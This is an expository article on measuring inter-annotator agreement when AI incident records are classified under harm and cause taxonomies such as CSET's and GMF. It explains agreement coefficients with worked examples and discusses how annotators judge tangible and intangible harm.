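# Inter-annotator agreement when classifying AI incidents under risk taxonomies

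## Incident records, the taxonomies applied to them, and how agreement is measured

Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators working independently give the same item the same label. Researchers measure it when labelling depends on judgement. In the study of AI incidents, the items are records of events in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm or near harm. The labels describe the harm, its severity, or what went wrong with the system or its use. Annotators, whether people or language models, often choose different labels for the same record.

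Disagreement between annotators matters most when someone uses the labels to look for a precedent, meaning an earlier recorded incident that shows the same failure as the one under review. Because a second annotator might have assigned different labels, a developer who finds no records under "distributional bias" may wrongly conclude that her system's fault is new, and a reviewer who finds forty may wrongly conclude that the fault is already documented.

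### How a report becomes an incident record

Much of this labelling starts from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue that aims to make similar incidents less likely. When *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed it, the database held more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports. A report is a source document such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. An incident record, which AIID calls an incident ID, is the editors' short account of one event and may be based on several reports.

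*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how an editor gets from a source to an incident record. The editor enters the source as a report, keeping its text as published, and then makes four checks. First, the source must describe a specific event. Second, the harm must be of a kind that would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Third, the event must have caused a consequential harm or involved a credible chain of events that nearly caused one. Fourth, the editor searches the database for the same event. A source about a known event joins the existing record, and a new event gets a new record, though it is often hard to tell whether an event is new. For a new record, the editor writes a title, chooses a date, describes the event in about 500 characters, and names the alleged developer, deployer, harmed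 parties and systems.

An AIID record does not establish that the harm took place. AIID's editors record public allegations without adjudicating them, which is why so many of its titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". Collections also differ in scope. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the OECD's definition covers only harm that has occurred, while the AIAAIC repository, another public collection, also includes events that could cause harm.

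The AI Incident Database (AIID) gets its labels for harm, cause and severity from taxonomies contributed by outside groups. These groups remain responsible for their taxonomies, according to the database's *List of taxonomies*. AIID hosts several taxonomies at once on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Its admission criteria, the *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), require definitions clear enough to resolve disputes over classification but set no minimum rate of agreement between annotators.

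### The taxonomies

The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its underlying framework, set out in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), divides harm into tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify (a broken arm, lost income), and intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly (psychological harm, loss of trust). Annotators also record whether the harm occurred or only could have occurred, and whether a clear chain of events links it to an AI system's behaviour.

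The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, from Pittaras and McGregor's *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), classifies AI incidents by cause. Annotators record what the system was for (such as face recognition), what technology it used, and which technical faults led to the harm. Press reports seldom give enough detail to identify the faults with certainty, so annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". They can also add new labels.

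Two more taxonomies come from the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a catalogue of risks drawn from earlier classifications. The causal taxonomy has three fields: entity (AI, human or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). The domain taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains, though AIID's page still lists only 23. A language model assigned these labels in AIID. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that passes the reports on each incident to the model, which returns the classifications with a short justification for each.

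Taxonomy coverage in the AI Incident Database (AIID) is uneven. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET labels and 188 with GMF labels. The entity counts on AIID's *MIT* page add up to 988 incidents. Sidhu and colleagues write that nobody has applied any of the hosted taxonomies to the full database. But the maintainers of a separate site, the AI Incident Tracker, report in its *Incident Timeline* that they ran a language-model pipeline with the MIT taxonomies over all of AIID's incidents. A search of AIID by CSET or GMF label therefore covers only part of the database, so an empty result is weak evidence that no precedent exists.

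Sidhu and colleagues divide the four taxonomies by purpose. CSET's taxonomy and MIT's domain taxonomy describe the harm an incident caused, while GMF and MIT's causal taxonomy describe why it happened. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist at dusk. Under CSET's taxonomy, the annotator would record a tangible harm, a physical injury. Under GMF, the annotator might enter "generalization failure" as a potential cause, since the car may have met conditions unlike those in its training data. Under MIT's causal taxonomy, the labels would probably be AI, unintentional and post-deployment. A second annotator could agree about the injury but choose a different technical fault, because news reports mention the injury but usually don't identify the fault.

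The division is less clear for the MIT domains than for the other three. Mylius notes that they classify types of risk rather than types of harm and have no category for physical injury, financial loss or damage to property, so he added a separate severity scale based on CSET's categories. The cyclist's injury would most naturally fall under "lack of capability or robustness", the most common subdomain on AIID's page with 253 incidents. That label describes a deficiency of the system rather than the harm to the cyclist, so incidents that caused different harms can share an MIT domain label.

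### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of records to which two annotators give the same label:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{records with matching labels}}{\text{all records labelled by both}}$$

Its weakness is that annotators who never read the records would also match some of the time, and would match often if one label were very common. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts that expected agreement:

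$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here $p_{1c}$ is the share of records to which the first annotator gives label $c$, and $p_{2c}$ is the second annotator's share. Their product is the share of records that both would be expected to label $c$ if each labelled at random at those rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance level.

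Let two annotators judge 100 incident records as "harm" or "no harm". Both choose "harm" for 70 records and "no harm" for 10. They split on the other 20, with each of them choosing "harm" in ten. Percentage agreement is 80%. Each annotator has used "harm" for 80 records and "no harm" for 20, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

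If the mix of records changes so that both annotators choose "harm" for 40 and "no harm" for 40, and the 20 splits stay the same, agreement is still 80%. But each label now accounts for half of each annotator's choices, so chance agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.60.

Kappa depends on how common each label is as well as on how often the annotators match. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of agreement measures, discusses low kappa alongside high raw agreement as the "kappa paradox". The lower kappa in the first set reflects weak agreement on the rarer label, although some researchers treat such low values as a defect of the coefficient. When one annotator in that set chose "no harm", the other agreed in only 10 of 20 cases, compared with 70 of 80 for "harm". In the second set, the other annotator agreed in 40 of 50 cases for each label. The raw agreement of 80% does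 not show how unreliable the "no harm" label is in the first set.

The effect can be large in AIID's data. Of the 988 incidents with a timing label from MIT's causal taxonomy, 958 are "post-deployment". Two annotators who each used the three timing labels in those proportions would agree by chance on 94% of records. If they actually agreed on 95%, kappa would be about 0.16. The intent labels are more evenly split (560 unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 other), so chance agreement is 50%, and 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90. A single agreement percentage for the whole causal taxonomy would hide this difference.

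### More annotators, ordered scales and sets of labels

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who label every record. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of annotators per record: it averages the share of agreeing pairs over all records and takes chance agreement from the pooled label counts. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible still, since it allows for missing labels and for ordered or numerical scales. Its starting point is disagreement:

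$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between annotators on the same record, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. For unordered categories, a pair of labels counts as 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For numerical scales, the squared difference between the labels can be used instead. James treats alpha as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa when there are two annotators, unordered categories and no missing labels. The two are close but not exactly equivalent, because kappa is calculated from each annotator's label shares separately, while alpha uses the pooled shares.

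The gap widens when one annotator consistently chooses a label more often than the other does. The table adds a third set of 100 records, in which the same annotator chose that label in all 20 disagreements. It also includes Gwet's AC1, which some researchers prefer when labels are very unevenly distributed. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but for two labels its chance term is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of records given one label, averaged across both annotators.

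| Both "harm" / both "no harm" / only first "harm" / only second "harm" | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 80% | 0.375 | 0.378 | 0.706 |
| 40 / 40 / 10 / 10 | 80% | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.600 |
| 70 / 10 / 20 / 0 | 80% | 0.412 | 0.378 | 0.706 |

A researcher could truthfully report agreement on the first set as 0.38 or 0.71, depending on the coefficient. Kappa also rises slightly in the third set, even though one annotator clearly has a lower threshold for "harm" than the other, because this difference reduces the agreement expected by chance. A coefficient is therefore of little use without its name and the counts used to calculate it.

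Severity needs different treatment, because its levels have an order. The AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, for example, has five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 kinds of harm. Two annotators who differ by one level have nearly agreed; two who choose the opposite ends have not. For ordered labels *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends weighted versions of kappa or alpha. Quadratic weighted kappa is

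$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the share of records that the first annotator places at level $i$ and the second at level $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $k$ is the number of levels. On a five-level scale a one-level difference has a weight of 1/16, a two-level difference 4/16, and a difference between the two extremes 1.

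This partial credit for near misses can produce very high values. Suppose both annotators spread 100 records evenly over the five levels, match exactly on half of them, and differ by one level on the rest. Ordinary kappa is then 0.375, and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.875. Weighted kappa is the better guide for a user who wants a rough ranking of incidents by severity. Ordinary kappa is more suitable for a user who needs to know which incidents reached the "severe" threshold, since a one-level difference can put a record on the wrong side of that threshold.

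GMF raises another problem: an incident can carry several labels at once. In the first batch of 41 incidents, Pittaras and McGregor report an average of 3.78 technical failure causes per incident. If one annotator lists distributional bias, limited dataset and generalization failure, and another lists distributional bias, generalization failure and underfitting, a strict comparison scores a failure to agree, although they share two causes. The Jaccard index gives partial credit by dividing the number of shared labels by the number of distinct labels that either annotator used:

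$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The example scores 2/4, or 0.5, and averaging the scores of all records gives the dataset's score. The Jaccard index does not correct for chance. If both annotators attach "lack of transparency" to almost everything, their score rises even if they read the reports no more closely. A researcher can correct for this by using one minus the Jaccard index as the measure of disagreement in Krippendorff's alpha. A Jaccard value of 0.5 is not comparable to a kappa of 0.5.

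### Thresholds and sampling error

Authors commonly describe their results in words taken from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| Below 0.00 | Poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Klaus Krippendorff set a stricter standard for alpha. He considered values above 0.80 reliable enough to draw conclusions from, values between 0.67 and 0.80 enough for tentative conclusions only, and lower values unreliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, sets the threshold for acceptable agreement at 0.6. A value of 0.63 could therefore be described as "substantial", acceptable or unreliable, depending on the standard used.

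These cut-offs are conventions. Landis and Koch called their own divisions arbitrary, and no calculation links 0.67 or 0.80 to the number of wrong decisions that would result from using the labels. How much agreement is enough depends on how the labels will be used. A chart of broad trends can still be useful despite a good deal of random disagreement, but a decision about a single incident may depend on one label.

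Small samples add a further difficulty. A rough standard error for Cohen's kappa, where $N$ is the number of records, is

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{N(1-p_e)^2}}$$

The standard error for the first worked example is 0.125, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.62. The interval for the second runs from 0.44 to 0.76. With 100 records, agreement in the first example could therefore be anywhere from "slight" to "substantial". With 20 records in the same proportions, the interval would run from below zero to above 0.9. James considers confidence intervals essential for this reason.

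### Agreement, correctness and consensus

Two annotators can agree and both be wrong. They usually read the same reports, so an error in a newspaper story can mislead them both. Atherton and McGregor describe a deepfake determination that later reporting throws into doubt, and they tell editors to revise such a record, or to remove it if the evidence for AI involvement is discredited. Annotators who had all labelled the original record as a deepfake would still have agreed perfectly. Shared training can have a similar effect if the instructions lead everyone to the same mistaken reading.

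Agreement limits how accurate annotators can be on average. If each record has exactly one right label, at most one of two disagreeing annotators can be right, so the pair's average accuracy cannot exceed $(1+p_o)/2$, which is 90% at 80% agreement. High agreement does not guarantee high accuracy, however, because both annotators can choose the same wrong label. For some questions, such as whether a violent video psychologically harmed a child, there may be no independent fact to check the answers against, or none that anyone outside the event could establish.

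Published labels are often consensus labels, which annotators settle on after discussing their disagreements. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators independently classify each incident under CSET's taxonomy, and the annotations then go through peer review. Discussion may improve the labels, since one annotator may have missed a sentence that the other saw, but it also hides the disagreement. The final labels don't show whether the annotators initially agreed 95% or 55% of the time, so an agreement coefficient has to be calculated from the labels they assigned before discussion. The AI Incident Database has a separate taxonomy entry for an individual CSET annotator, *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, and labels of that kind can be used for this calculation.

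The same distinction affects claims about language models. The AI Incident Tracker reports that its model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. But a consensus tends to smooth out individual experts' slips and idiosyncrasies, so a third expert would probably match it better than he or she would match either colleague alone. A model that only equals the expert-to-expert figure could therefore still be less reliable than another expert. Testing this would require comparing the model and a new expert with the same consensus, on the same records, when neither had taken part in the discussion.

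## What CSET's annotators report about disagreement over harm

CSET's researchers report that their annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than about tangible harm. Clearer definitions and extra questions reduced the disagreement but did not end it. They do not report how often annotators disagreed, but they have published their definitions and the questions annotators answered. These show where two careful readers of the same news story could give different answers.

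### The definition of AI harm

Under CSET's definition, an incident counts as AI harm only if it has all four of these elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and that system's behaviour. An entity is a person, place or thing, such as a patient, a company or a river. A harm event is harm that definitely occurred, while a harm issue is harm that did not occur but reasonably could have.

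Hoffmann and Frase count a harm as AI harm only if it would not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour, though the system need not be the only cause. They contrast two crashes. In 2017 an AI-powered driverless metro train in Delhi ran into a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. This was not AI harm, because the train's AI functions had nothing to do with the crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. This was AI harm, because the car's model had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised her late. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) calls the series of events between a system's deployment and the harmful outcome the "chain of harm".

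CSET's definition of an AI system covers machine learning and other contemporary techniques but leaves out rule-based and statistical algorithms. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a formula that doctors had used for decades to estimate kidney function. Its multiplier for race understated the risk to African American patients. The formula is directly linked to the harm, but CSET does not count the case as AI harm because the formula is not an AI system under this definition. An organisation with a broader definition of AI would count it.

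These conditions exclude a large share of the incidents that CSET's annotators reviewed. The AI Incident Database publishes two counts by sector, one for all annotated incidents and one for those that meet CSET's definition. The count for education falls from 15 to 6 and the count for health and social work from 15 to 7, while law enforcement falls only from 16 to 14. The total across all sectors falls by about a third, from 268 to 174, although an incident can appear under more than one sector. A different answer on a single element can therefore change whether an incident is counted.

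Requiring four elements also means annotators can disagree about any of the four. If two annotators matched on each element 95% of the time, and their mismatches were independent, they would match on all four for only about 81% of incidents. They would reach the same verdict more often, because they can reject an incident for different reasons. One annotator might reject the Delhi crash because the AI system did not cause it, and another because she doubts that the train's controller was AI. Both would record "not AI harm", so comparing only their verdicts would not reveal the disagreement.

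### Separate criteria for tangible and intangible harm

Annotators assess tangible and intangible harm separately, and the criteria are looser for intangible harm:

| Element | Tangible harm | Intangible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Physical injury or death, financial loss, damage to property, infrastructure or the environment | Detrimental content, differential treatment, violation of rights or democratic norms |
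| How close it came | Harm event, near-miss or other harm issue | No distinction between events and issues |
| Who experienced it | A specific entity that someone could in principle identify | A class or subgroup that the annotator can characterise |
| AI system and direct link | Required | Required |

A near-miss is a harm issue in which only luck, randomness or an unusual intervention prevented the harm. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the levels with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. It is a harm event if the car runs the light and injures a pedestrian, and a near-miss if the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue without imminent danger, because the same failure could plausibly injure someone later.

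The threshold for tangible harm is low enough that scraped skin counts as an injury, so annotators do not have to agree on how bad an injury must be before they record it. Hoffmann and Frase report that death was the harm people identified most consistently.

For intangible harm, CSET restricted its annotators to three types "of special interest". The first is detrimental content, which includes misinformation and hate speech. The second is differential treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race or religion. The third is violations of human rights, civil rights, civil liberties and democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose these types because they were fairly common in the database, mattered to policymakers and were relatively easy to assess. They accept that privacy violations and psychological harm also matter, but left both for possible later editions.

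An incident can involve both kinds of harm. The Dutch tax authority relied on a risk prediction system when it wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The families lost their payments and many fell into debt, which is tangible harm. The system also treated a second nationality as a sign of risk, which led to differential treatment of immigrant families. CSET's annotators answer separate questions about the two kinds of harm, so they do not have to choose between them.

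### The questions annotators answer

The AI Incident Database lists all the questions. An annotator first answers eight about context. Four cover whether the incident occurred in a setting with physical objects, whether it occurred in the entertainment industry, whether it was about a study of data instead of the AI itself, and whether anyone had deployed or sold the system. The other four concern tests and demonstrations by developers or users, in controlled or operational conditions. The annotator then uses the answers to judge whether harm was to be expected in that setting.

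The annotator next answers the questions about tangible harm. She first records whether harm occurred or how close it came to occurring, regardless of whether AI was involved. She then records whether the incident involved an AI system, whether the technology is directly and clearly linked to the outcome, and whether a potentially identifiable entity experienced the harm.

Annotators can answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" on the causal link. "Yes" means that the technology's behaviour was part of the chain of harm and that the harm may not have occurred if the technology had acted differently. "No" means that its behaviour has no link to the outcome, and "maybe" means that the link is unclear. On the question about the AI system, annotators answer "maybe" when they cannot tell an AI system from ordinary automation or a set of expert rules.

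Finally, the annotator uses her own judgement to assess the level of tangible AI harm, taking into account her earlier answers and CSET's definitions. Two annotators could therefore give the same earlier answers and still choose different levels. If an annotator marks the level as unclear or leaves it blank, CSET asks her to explain why in a note.

The intangible harm questions are similar. The annotator records whether the incident involved detrimental content, differential treatment or a violation of rights, and whether it affected a minor or people's access to public services. She again answers the questions about the AI system and the causal link, decides whether a characterisable group experienced the harm, and finally assesses whether the AI system caused an intangible harm of special interest.

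Some of the wording could produce disagreement. Hoffmann and Frase require that the harm *would* not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour, while the database's definition of "yes" requires only that it *may* not have occurred. Suppose a car's driver-assistance system brakes late and the car hits a pedestrian who stepped out suddenly. An annotator who thinks earlier braking might have saved the pedestrian could answer "yes" under the database's definition but only "maybe" under Hoffmann and Frase's.

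The question about detrimental content has a similar problem. CSET lists detrimental content as one of three types of intangible harm, but according to its definition in the database, such content is often not harmful in itself. Two annotators could agree that an incident involved a deepfake and still disagree about whether the deepfake was a harm.

The database's definition for tests that developers ran in operational conditions contradicts itself. It includes instructions to answer "yes" if the test took place in controlled conditions and to answer "no" in the same case. This looks like a copying error. CSET's annotators had a separate annotation guide, which may have had the right wording, but anyone working from the database's definitions would have to guess.

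### How CSET produced its labels, and for how many incidents

After the two annotators' independent classifications and the peer review, CSET checked a random sample of annotations for quality before publication. The database's account of this procedure includes a warning that mistakes still happen and an invitation to readers to report them. It does not give the share of annotations that CSET checked, the number it corrected, or a rule for settling disagreements that remained after peer review.

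The reported size of the dataset varies by source and date. CSET created the first edition of its taxonomy in 2021 and published 100 annotations with it. According to its public repository (CSET, 2023), which it evidently updated after 2023, CSET developed the second edition and applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped annotating. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 in September 2024, and Hoffmann referred only to more than 200 in October 2025. CSET may have annotated some incidents without publishing the labels, which would explain the gap.

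Hoffmann notes that CSET did not select these incidents at random and that they did not represent the whole database. Even a precise agreement figure would therefore apply only to this selection. It might be too high for the full database if CSET chose well-documented incidents, or too low if it chose difficult ones.

The annotators were also a small group. Hoffmann and Frase thank five by name and credit them with critical thought during the taxonomy's development. People who helped write a definition, or heard colleagues argue over it, may share an understanding of it that isn't in the written guide. New annotators with only the guide would probably agree less often.

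### Why intangible harm is the hard case

Hoffmann and Frase found that their annotators disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred than about whether tangible harm had. A sentence in a report can usually settle a disagreement about a tangible harm such as a broken arm, but intangible harm often leaves no comparable evidence. Hoffmann and Frase also found that communities with different backgrounds and values may understand the same category of harm differently.

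CSET's annotators give the example of a football match in Scotland in October 2020. The club, Inverness Caledonian Thistle, had installed an AI-powered camera to follow the ball for a live broadcast. The camera kept following an official's bald head instead, and viewers missed much of the play. Some people would call this an inconvenience or a disappointment. Others would say that the fans or the official suffered emotional distress, and therefore harm. Both groups could accept every fact in the news reports and still disagree about how unpleasant an experience has to be before it is a harm, so more reporting would not settle the question.

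In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 80*, CSET's published label for intangible harm of special interest is "no", although the editors' summary lists livestream viewers as the harmed party. These entries are compatible because emotional distress is not one of CSET's three special types. An annotator who thinks the official was distressed and one who finds the incident trivial should both answer "no". The label therefore does not show which view CSET's annotators took, and a researcher who used it to measure agreement could record a match between two people who disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

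CSET probably made its labels more consistent by narrowing the categories, but the second edition leaves out psychological harm as a separate type, so users cannot search for it. This kind of harm is common: the AI Incident Database lists 18 incidents of it under the first edition, one more than for harm to physical health or safety. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, whose first ten harm categories derive from CSET's, later added a category for psychological harm.

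Paeth and colleagues describe another difficulty, which is telling whether an intangible harm definitely occurred or only could have. Suppose a recommendation system shows false claims about an election to thousands of people. A reporter can establish that people saw the claims, but seldom whether the claims changed what anyone believed. Hoffmann and Frase add that the reports in the database often lack the detail needed to decide, so they stopped asking annotators to separate intangible events from intangible issues.

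Merging actual and possible intangible harm under one label spares annotators a distinction they draw unreliably. But the label can then refer to discrimination that a court has confirmed or to discrimination that might happen. A developer looking for a precedent in which people were actually harmed would have to read the reports behind each record.

CSET set a stricter rule for discrimination. Annotators should answer "yes" only when there is clear evidence that it occurred, and "unsure" when accounts conflict. They should not infer discrimination from expectation alone. The rule probably prevents some disagreement, since an annotator who expects face recognition to be biased is not allowed to rely on that expectation. But annotators still have to decide what counts as clear evidence. One may accept a journalist's test with a few dozen photographs, while another wants a formal audit.

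CSET's researchers say that disagreement was more frequent for intangible harm, but annotators can also disagree about tangible harm. For example, whether a car's failure at a red light was a near-miss or only a harm issue can depend on how close a pedestrian was, and a witness may have misjudged the distance. Annotators who agree that a crash injured someone can still disagree about whether the AI system caused it.

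### What reduced the disagreement, and what remained

Paeth and colleagues list reducing variation between annotators as one of the main purposes of CSET's taxonomy, alongside identifying tangible and intangible harm and separating events, near-misses and issues. CSET repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures as annotators worked through incidents. Paeth and colleagues report that the questions about an incident's setting and conditions helped by focusing annotators on the essential details.

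Such questions could help in at least two ways. An annotator who has to check whether a system was on public roads or on a closed test track is less likely to miss the sentence that gives the answer. The questions also give annotators shared expectations. According to the AI Incident Database, damage and injury are more likely where physical objects are involved, and detrimental content is less likely in entertainment, where people expect less truthfulness. Two annotators who have just marked an incident as entertainment may both lean towards "no harm".

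The first effect should make labels more accurate as well as more consistent. The second could make annotators agree on a wrong answer, for example if an entertainment app spread a damaging fake video. CSET's researchers report no comparison of labels with and without the questions, so each effect's contribution is unknown.

Paeth and colleagues conclude that iterative development can reduce variation but cannot remove it, in part because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. This is plausible, especially for intangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase point out that countries differ so much over what counts as harm from libel that people look for the most favorable country in which to sue. But neither paper reports a test of this explanation. Some of the remaining disagreement could equally come from hurried reading, vague news reports or unclear instructions, and CSET could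 reduce that part further. If culture and experience were the main cause, each annotator's answers should lean in a consistent direction across many incidents, whereas careless errors would be more scattered.

Neither Hoffmann and Frase nor Paeth and colleagues give a percentage agreement, a kappa or any other coefficient, and neither do the database's pages on the taxonomy. Both papers instead offer testimony from people close to the work, including Frase, who is an author of both. This is good evidence that disagreement existed and persisted, since the designers of a taxonomy have little reason to invent a weakness in it, but much weaker evidence of how large the problem was. "More frequently" would be true whether annotators disagreed on 4% of tangible and 6% of intangible judgements or on 10% and 45%.

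### What the separate label sets would make it possible to calculate

The AI Incident Database has separate taxonomy entries for Annotator 1 and Annotator 3 (*CSETv1_Annotator-3*), which contain the same questions. Both pages give only definitions, with no labels for any incident, and the record of the Scottish match shows only CSET's final labels. Comparing a real disagreement field by field would require the underlying data, which may be in the database's downloadable snapshots.

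A researcher who had the labels could match the sets by incident number and calculate agreement for each question. Krippendorff's alpha would suit the data because each incident has labels from only two members of a larger group. The researcher could also check whether two annotators who chose different harm levels had already disagreed about the AI system, the causal link or the harmed entity. Comparing their labels with the published ones would show how often the final answer differed from one annotator's first choice.

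The researcher would first need to know whether the separate sets date from before or after peer review, since only labels from before any discussion show the original disagreement. The researcher would also need to know whether "Annotator 1" is always the same person. If it only means the first of two slots on a form, nobody could use the sets to test whether individual annotators consistently lean one way.

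The treatment of "maybe" could change the result considerably. Suppose two annotators answer the causal question for 100 incidents. Both choose "yes" for 60, "no" for 10 and "maybe" for 6. For another 20, one chooses "yes" and the other "maybe", and for the last 4, one chooses "no" and the other "maybe". Each annotator gives the "maybe" in half of the 20 and half of the 4, and no incident gets a "yes" from one and a "no" from the other.

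| Treatment of "maybe" | Incidents used | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third, unordered category | 100 | 76% | 0.48 |
| A midpoint between "no" and "yes", with quadratic weights | 100 | 76% | 0.75 |
| Excluded if either annotator chose it | 70 | 100% | 1.00 |

The last row is the most misleading because it leaves out the incidents that annotators found difficult. Scoring "maybe" as the midpoint is reasonable if it expresses partial confidence in a causal link, but less so if one annotator uses it for weak evidence and another uses it whenever a report doesn't address the link.

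The dataset is probably large enough to test CSET's main claim. If annotators agreed on 90% of tangible and 75% of intangible judgements across 214 incidents, and the two sets of judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference would be roughly 8 to 22 points. A difference of two or three points would be too small to detect.

The comparison would also have to account for differences in the questions. Annotators choose among several levels of tangible harm but do not separate events from issues for intangible harm, so they have more opportunities to disagree about tangible harm. A researcher could correct for this by merging the tangible levels into a single category of harm or possible harm. The result would probably still understate how hard intangible harm is to classify, because CSET had already removed psychological harm and the distinction between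 events and issues from its annotators' task.

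## How causes are assigned when reports do not state them

News reports seldom identify the technical fault behind an incident, so annotators who label causes under the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy have to infer much of what they record. Pittaras and McGregor designed a workflow for this, in which annotators combine the reports with technical knowledge and labels from similar incidents. Nobody appears to have published how often two annotators who follow it reach the same answer.

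### From goal to cause in incident 72

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate the workflow with incident 72 in the AI Incident Database. In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank posted a photograph of himself leaning against a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. According to one of the 26 reports on the incident, Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested the man and questioned him for several hours before they realised the mistake.

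| What the annotator does | Result for incident 72 |
|---|---|
| Labels the system's goal from the reports | Translation |
| Retrieves labelled incidents with the same goal | Incident 59 (gender bias in Google Translate) and incident 216 (a Chinese app that translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur) |
| Infers the likely methods from the reports, the retrieved incidents and expert knowledge | Neural Network, Distributional Learning |
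| Searches again, this time by method as well | No further incidents in the published example |
| Infers the likely technical failure causes from everything gathered so far | Distributional Bias, Limited Training Data |

The evidence gets weaker further down the table. Every report makes clear that the system was for translation. "Neural Network" also has good support, because one report mentions that Facebook had announced a move to neural machine translation that August. "Limited Training Data" is based on a more general remark that Arabic has many dialects and that translation services often mistranslate it. No passage in the example mentions a bias in Facebook's data. The annotator seems to have inferred "Distributional Bias" from expert knowledge about such systems and perhaps from the two retrieved incidents, both of which involved prejudice against a group.

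At the time, Haaretz reported another explanation from Arabic speakers, who said that a transliteration of the caption resembled the verb "to hurt". *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calls that description puzzling. An annotator who accepted the Arabic speakers' explanation might have looked for a fault in how the software handled spelling and chosen neither of the published causes.

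### "Known" and "potential" labels

For each label, the annotator links one or more passages from the reports, marks the label as "known" or "potential", and writes a rationale. Pittaras and McGregor define "known" as near-certainty and "potential" as above-average certainty. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines them as "almost certainly" and "probably".

"Known" does not mean that a report states the fact. Annotators choose the marker by weighing all their evidence, including similar incidents and their own expertise, so one annotator may consider an inference nearly certain when a colleague considers it only probable. Four labels are among the five most common in both the "known" and the "potential" lists for their field:

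| Label | Incidents marked "known" | Incidents marked "potential" |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Object Detection (technology) | 74 | 22 |
| Convolutional Neural Network (technology) | 47 | 39 |
| Generalization Failure (cause) | 68 | 24 |
| Distributional Bias (cause) | 39 | 25 |

These counts may only reflect better evidence in some incidents than in others, but anyone who measures agreement still has to decide how to treat the "known" and "potential" labels. If one annotator enters distributional bias as known and another enters it as potential, they agree on the cause but not on their confidence in it. AIID stores the two labels in separate fields, so a researcher who compared only the "known" fields would record a disagreement about the cause itself.

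The linked passages and rationales can show where two annotators' reasoning diverged. If one had linked the remark about dialects in incident 72 and the other the remark about transliteration, they would have relied on different evidence. If both had linked the same sentence but chosen different causes, they would have differed in their technical judgement or in how they understood the labels. CSET's harm labels are not linked to specific sentences in the reports in this way.

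### How much annotators had to guess

Pittaras and McGregor's first batch contained 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. Annotators gave each incident an average of 3.78 technical failure causes, 1.20 goals, and 2.43 methods or technologies. They marked 51.32% of these labels as only "potential".

Labels for methods and causes were uncertain more often than that overall percentage. The averages imply about 304 labels, made up of 49 goals, 100 methods and 155 causes, and 51.32% of them, or about 156, were marked "potential". Pittaras and McGregor describe goals as nearly always known. If all 49 goals were known, then all 156 "potential" labels were among the 255 methods and causes, so about 61% of those were uncertain.

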